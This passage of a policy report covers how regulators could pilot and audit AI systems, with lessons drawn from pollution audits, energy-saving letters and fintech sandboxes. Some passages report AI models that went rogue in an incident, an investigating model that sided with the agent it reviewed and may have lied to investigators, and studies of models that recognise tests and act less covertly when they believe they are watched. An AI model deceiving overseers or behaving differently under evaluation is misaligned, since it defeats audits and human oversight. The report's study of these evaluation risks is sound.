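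The analysis relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this reliance could weaken the investigation. California's independence rules cover an auditor's money, jobs and earlier work, but not whose AI model the auditor uses. The agency could require an IVO to repeat a sample of its analysis with another company's model.

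The four-company pilot had better access and more editorial freedom, but METR acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Because companies could withdraw silently, readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also depends on good relations with developers, which it says influenced how hard it resisted redactions. It also says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a regulator would need when choosing which developer to inspect.

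An evaluator in this position can still publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. This kind of review needs expert readers more than computing power, so it may be the easiest part of an IVO's work to introduce quickly.

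Testing the models themselves is harder. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Tests with some expert work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks. The institute considered the science too immature to certify that a system was safe, and did not know how often a quick test would miss a danger that a longer one would find.

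In July 2026 the institute was still warning that cheap tests can make AI models look less capable of cyber attacks than they are, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This is a serious problem for a market in audits, because an IVO that charges a fixed fee makes more money by running fewer tests, which may also produce the result its client wants.

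### Should the law or the pilot come first?

The best argument for legislating first is that voluntary evaluation depends on the company's permission. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, and any company could have left METR's pilot after an awkward finding. More voluntary pilots would not show how auditors handle a developer that refuses to hand over its records, because that developer would not take part. The UK faces the same problem because its pre-release testing is also voluntary. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister has defended the arrangement without ruling out legislation.

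Delay also has a downside, because developers will keep releasing more capable models while regulators study audits of the old ones. Supporters of California's approach can add that a voluntary scheme is itself a trial. Nobody has to buy an audit, so a bad approval rule will do less damage than in a compulsory scheme.

The case for piloting first is that a bad audit can be worse than none. A hospital that buys a model partly because a state-approved IVO has examined it may do less testing of its own. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a buyer who sees the words "state-approved" may never read it. Letting the company choose and pay its auditor adds to the risk, since experiments in other fields suggest that payment arrangements affect what auditors report.

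California's sequence is easier to defend than Illinois's. The agency has not written its approval criteria yet, so it can still test them, and developers can ignore the scheme if it is poor. But the voluntary period will be a useful trial only if the agency collects results that SB 813 does not require IVOs to report. Illinois deals better with developers who would never volunteer, but it requires them to buy a service whose quality nobody can yet measure well.

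### What California could measure before 2028

The agency has about 13 months before its criteria are due. The criteria in SB 813 are only a minimum, so the agency could probably also ask applicants to take part in a joint exercise, though the act provides no money for one.

The most useful exercise would have two applicants separately audit the same developer. For example, both might examine the same 40 controls, such as who can switch off monitoring or how staff report an incident, and each mark four as faulty but agree on only two.

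| | Second IVO finds a fault | Second IVO finds none |
|---|---|---|
| First IVO finds a fault | 2 | 2 |
| First IVO finds none | 2 | 34 |

The two IVOs agree on 36 of the 40 controls, or 90 per cent. But two auditors who each marked four controls at random would agree on 82 per cent on average, because most controls would pass both times. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

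(90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The agency should ask for the whole table, because a single figure of 90 per cent would not show how often the auditors disagreed about faults.

The agency can also use the table to estimate roughly how many faults both IVOs missed. The second IVO found two of the four faults that the first one found, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. It found four in total, so there are probably about eight. The two IVOs found six different faults between them, so they probably both missed about two. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate will be too low if some faults are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard. With numbers this small, the agency would also have to combine results from several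 developers for a reliable estimate.

Four developers with two IVOs each would mean eight audits. If each audit used as much computing as the OpenAI investigation, the model usage alone would cost $3.2 million. An ordinary audit might need far less, and one purpose of the exercise would be to find out how much less. The agency should record staff time and value any free usage at the price an IVO would normally pay.

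The agency could learn more from the same eight audits by asking each IVO to write down its conclusions after two days and again at the end. If the conclusions usually changed, as they did at OpenAI, the agency would have grounds to set a minimum audit length. It could also have the IVOs run both cheap and expensive tests on the same models to see how often the cheap ones miss a danger.

Two IVOs could agree and both be wrong. To test their accuracy, the agency could give them a developer's records from shortly before a known failure and see whether they identify the weakness that caused it. The IVOs must not have already heard about the failure, which rules out the Hugging Face incident. Developers could supply private examples, mixed with records from periods when nothing went wrong, so that an IVO could not score well by finding fault with everything.

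Eight audits would be too few to show whether payment affects the findings. The agency could enlarge the sample by including companies that use ordinary AI products, such as hiring software, because California's audit rules are not limited to frontier models. At half the companies, it could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, while the other half would choose and pay their own. If the auditors chosen by companies found noticeably fewer faults, the agency could add random assignment to its criteria for IVOs. It might need new legislation to apply the same rule to every registered auditor by 2029.

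## Whether pilot results hold at full scale

Every pilot rests on the assumption that results from a few places will hold everywhere else. Few AI schemes have gone from a carefully measured pilot to full scale, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Economists have followed pollution audits, energy-saving letters and teaching contracts beyond small trials, and the effects were often smaller in wider use.

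### Changing who pays the pollution auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had third-party pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court ordered them. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

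The experiment in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers and the board put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
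- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of those plants so the researchers could compare honesty under the two systems.

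Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new rules cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the change did not come simply from better firms joining.

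About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the 0.21 estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

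The dirtiest plants responded most because they faced the toughest enforcement. When the board acted on readings just above the limit, it rarely threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity. When it acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it did one or the other over 70 per cent of the time. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

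### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not consent until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment. Plants now pay a fixed fee.

In 2015, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. The on-site rechecks had still not begun four years later, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) from 3ie, an organisation that funded the research. Officials were instead reviewing the auditors' reports themselves.

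That omission matters because Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package and could not measure what each part contributed. They expected the parts to depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could pay its randomly assigned auditor on the side for a clean report. They also found signs that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when the bonus began. Gujarat's statewide scheme may still be a great improvement, but the 80 per cent figure comes from a test of a stricter scheme than the one the state adopted.

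According to 3ie, two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the reform but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing auditors to build on. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors and leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

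### Copying the design for AI evaluators

California could try random assignment and a common fund on ordinary AI products, such as hiring software. If 50 of 100 suppliers were under the new rules and each audit cost $50,000, the fund would need $2.5 million. Rechecking ten suppliers in each group would add $1 million at the same price. The regulator would have to raise this money through a levy or from taxpayers, whereas the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their fund themselves.

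Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking a measurement of chimney emissions. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings suggested a false report. Two AI evaluators often use different tests, so their results might differ only because one looked for bias and the other for invented facts. Before rechecking audits, the regulator would have to agree on a common set of checks and make each supplier keep an exact copy of the version the first evaluator tested.

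Random assignment would need some limits, since an evaluator who can test hiring software may know nothing about medical imaging. The regulator could choose at random among evaluators with the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and this would suit AI companies with complicated internal systems. But longer assignments also give the evaluator and the company more time to become friendly, which makes the rechecks more important.

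There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, but a state could still apply the same rules to their auditors. The evidence for doing so would come from Gujarat and from ordinary AI products, and the effect among frontier developers would remain unmeasured. Better audits would probably change little if the regulator had no power to act on a bad report.

### Why the first sites were unusually good

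The Gujarat researchers included every eligible plant in their two regions, but most pilots begin with willing participants. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured how misleading that can be, using a programme run by Opower, a company that works with electricity suppliers. The programme mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By early 2013, it had been tested in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

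Each trial compared households that received the reports with similar households that did not, so its result was reliable for that site. Allcott used data from the first ten sites, which covered 508,000 households across the country, to predict savings of about 1.7 per cent of electricity use if every large supplier took part. His predictions for the next 101 sites, based on the same data, were too high by 0.40 or 0.64 percentage points, depending on the method. Nationally, an error of half a percentage point would amount to about $690 million worth of electricity a year.

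This was partly because suppliers in richer, more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Many suppliers also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and later expanded to others. Investor-owned suppliers mostly waited for results from elsewhere, and their customers saved less.

Allcott adjusted for household differences such as electric heating, swimming pools and home size, but his predictions still did not indicate which sites would do well. This is discouraging for AI pilots, because a regulator will usually know less about why one hospital or bank differs from another than Allcott knew about households.

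Choosing sites at random would have helped a great deal. The results averaged 1.31 per cent across all 111 sites, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. The average of ten sites drawn at random would fall within about 0.3 points of the overall average 19 times out of 20. The actual first ten averaged about 0.4 points too high, even though they included half a million households. Similarly, collecting more conversations at one enthusiastic hospital does little to make up for having no reluctant hospitals.

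In medicine, the same bias can lead to deaths. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, which accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found that the operation worked fairly well, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

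Volunteers can also make a product look less useful than it is. A hospital that volunteers may already check prescriptions carefully and gain little from an AI system that looks for errors, while a badly organised hospital might gain a lot. A regulator therefore cannot subtract a fixed amount from every pilot result. It should still use controlled trials, because Allcott found that trial results from other sites were more informative than non-experimental estimates from the same site.

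### Why effects shrink when programmes grow

Some results shrink because the early evidence exaggerated them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials with 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units". These teams try small changes, such as rewording a letter, to get more people to take up a service. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' own trials.

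The two groups contained different nudges, which accounts for part of the gap. But DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples. If many small trials test a nudge whose true effect is 2 points, each with a standard error of 3, an estimate has to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant successes, every published figure will be at least about three times too high, even if every trial was run correctly.

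AI pilots have the same weakness when companies control what the public sees, as they do with the EU's exit reports and did in METR's four-company pilot.

Other results shrink because a different organization takes over the work. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied teachers on fixed-term contracts in government primary schools. Pupils' test scores rose significantly when an international charity offered the contracts, but did not rise at all when the Kenyan government offered identical ones. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap, and J-PAL attributes it to political resistance and weak bureaucratic capacity.

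Pilots usually get the best staff, so an AI evaluation that works in a pilot may not work at full scale. The examiners who tried the NAIC's insurance questionnaire had training and weekly calls, but a state that adopts the form later may send it out without either. Before expanding a scheme, a regulator should run part of the pilot with ordinary staff and budgets and no help from the people who designed it.

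A full-scale program can also run short of testers. Many tests in Singapore's assurance pilot took 50 to 100 hours. At that rate, testing 10,000 applications would take 500,000 to a million hours, or roughly 300 to 600 people working full time for a year. The 16 testing firms that volunteered for the pilot may also be much better at the work than firms that enter the market later.

Companies also learn from taking a test. A developer in a pilot is taking it for the first time, but once a licence depends on the result, the developer has a reason to train for that test specifically. Auditors can also find new ways around a rule, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in Gujarat might fade over a longer period if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with auditors.

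### What financial sandboxes have shown

The best-studied regulatory sandbox is the UK FCA's, which opened to financial companies years before the FCA began testing AI. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined its first five cohorts, for which the FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants. They compared companies that had entered with those that would enter later. After entry, a company raised about 15 per cent (roughly $700,000) more capital over two years, and its probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. About 75 per cent of sandbox companies were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60 per cent of similar companies outside.

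Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. Companies in the sandbox did better than similar ones outside it, but they did not do significantly better after entering than before. This suggests that either the FCA picked promising companies or promising companies applied, and that taking part added little. The samples were small, with only 38 sandbox companies in the fundraising comparison, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The researchers did find that other start-ups in the same industries raised more money after a company entered the sandbox.

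Neither study can establish what the sandbox itself achieved, because the FCA did not choose companies at random. If it had drawn lots among eligible applicants, comparing winners with losers would have shown the sandbox's effect, though some of the most promising applicants would have missed out.

Even a clear effect on funding would not be evidence of safety. Investors care whether a company will make money, and a loan adviser that steers people into expensive debt can be very profitable. Cornelli and colleagues found that the rise in funding was strongest in the first two to four quarters after a company entered the sandbox. A sandbox test lasts about six months, so some of the extra money may have arrived before anyone had full results. Investors may have been responding to the FCA's decision to admit the company, or to the lower risk of trouble with regulators.

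Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to evaluate the benefits to consumers. To evaluate them, the FCA would have to follow customers, count wrongful refusals, complaints and money lost, and compare the results with those for similar customers elsewhere. More than 50 countries have copied the UK sandbox, so there should be enough sandboxes to try this.

### A product that changes during the trial

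The nudge letters and teaching contracts stayed much the same throughout their trials, but AI products often change during theirs. A company that updates its system every six weeks will use eight or nine versions in a year. If a year-long pilot covers 250 cases, each version handles about 30. By the rule of three, 30 cases without serious harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 10 per cent for that version. Pooling all 250 cases makes sense only if the updates made no important difference, which the regulator also needs to find out.

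A regulator could ask the company to freeze the system during the pilot. The results would then apply to one known version, but patients or customers would keep encountering faults the company already knew how to fix. The company might also stop selling that version before the pilot ends. A freeze with exceptions for urgent repairs is more practical, as long as the company records each repair and its date.

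For other updates, the regulator can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If their decisions differ in only 60 of 2,000 cases, reviewers can concentrate on those 60. This takes little work but misses any mistake that both versions make, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest.

Stored cases work less well for a chatbot that asks its own questions. A transcript contains a patient's answers to the old version, and the new version may ask something the patient never answered. The regulator would then need actors, simulated patients or a new period of supervised use. Repeating the full pilot after every small update would be too expensive, so the agreement should specify in advance which changes need which kind of retest. It should also cover changes made by suppliers, because a hospital may not know that another company has replaced the model in a product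 the hospital uses.

Retesting also has to cover variations on the problem that prompted the update. Otherwise, the fix may not last, as with Waymo's software for construction zones.

### When a model recognises a test

People may behave better when they know someone is watching. In Gujarat, plants knew their audit dates in advance, which is one reason the colleges' visits were unannounced. AI models can sometimes recognise a test from its contents.

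For a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better with transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than with ordinary chats. Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

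Another 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

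A system may look safer during a pilot than it will be afterwards. Shadow running reduces this risk because the system receives real cases. Supervised use is less reassuring if the system's instructions mention the pilot or say that a doctor will check every answer, since that text will be removed when supervision ends. The regulator should ask to see the instructions and keep them the same across stages as far as possible.

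A pilot can also look for a gap between tests and real use. If a chatbot makes serious errors in 1 per cent of test cases and 4 per cent of live ones, the live cases may be harder. To check, testers can run the live cases in the test environment. If the error rate stays near 4 per cent, the original test was too easy. If it falls to 1 per cent, the system is behaving differently in the two settings, and its test scores are a poor basis for a licence. This check takes more work than an ordinary test because someone has to remove personal details from the live cases without making them look artificial.

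### Remedies and what they cost

| Problem | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers are better than the rest | Select companies or sites at random | The regulator needs power to compel them, and reluctant sites take more work |
| Nobody knows what would have happened anyway | A control group | The regulator has to measure twice as many sites |
| Reviewers favour the product or the company | Blinded review, in which reviewers don't know whose answer they are judging | Extra reviewers, and time spent disguising cases |
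| Officials choose the pass mark after seeing the results | Benchmarks fixed in advance | An early choice may turn out to be wrong |
| Harm is rare or appears late | Incident reporting during and after the pilot | Staff to investigate, and a risk of punishing honest reporters |
| The system changes | Retesting after updates | Slower updates, and storage of old versions and cases |
| Only successes become public | Publication of every result, including failures | Some companies will refuse to join |
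| A temporary permission becomes permanent | An expiry date | Users may lose a service they rely on |

Random selection and a control group are the hardest remedies to add later, so the regulator should plan them first. If it intends to expand a scheme anyway, it can get both fairly easily by drawing lots for the order in which sites join. With 60 clinics, 20 chosen at random could start in January and the others a year later. The 40 still waiting would serve as the control group until then, and every clinic would eventually get the product if the results are good. The regulator has to refuse keen clinics that press to go first, because letting them would bring back the bias that Allcott found.

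In a simple blinded review, reviewers could receive a mix of recommendations from doctors and from the AI, all in the same format, and judge whether each one is safe. They may still recognise the AI's style, so the regulator should ask them to guess the source of each recommendation and check how often they are right. Using the same format also removes information, such as how the AI questioned a patient, which another reviewer may have to judge separately.

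Benchmarks need some flexibility because a pilot may show that the planned measure is useless. The regulator can publish any change with its reasons and report results on both the old and new measures. It should also define what counts as an incident before the pilot starts. If each company decides what to count, the totals will be as hard to compare as California's old disengagement reports. In the first few months, a rise in reported incidents may mean only that staff have learned to report them, so the regulator should check a random sample of cases from companies that report none.

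Publishing failures will discourage some companies from volunteering, but a regulator can limit this effect by delaying publication until the company has had time to fix a dangerous fault. The regulator should announce every pilot at the start, with its planned size and measures, so that outsiders will know a result is missing even if a company withdraws.

An expiry date is only useful if it has consequences. California's free-ride pilots for driverless cars have in practice become permanent. A better rule would end permission on the expiry date unless the regulator publishes the results and decides to renew it, with the decision due three months earlier. If the regulator decides not to renew, a clinic would have those three months to move its patients back to an ordinary prescriber.
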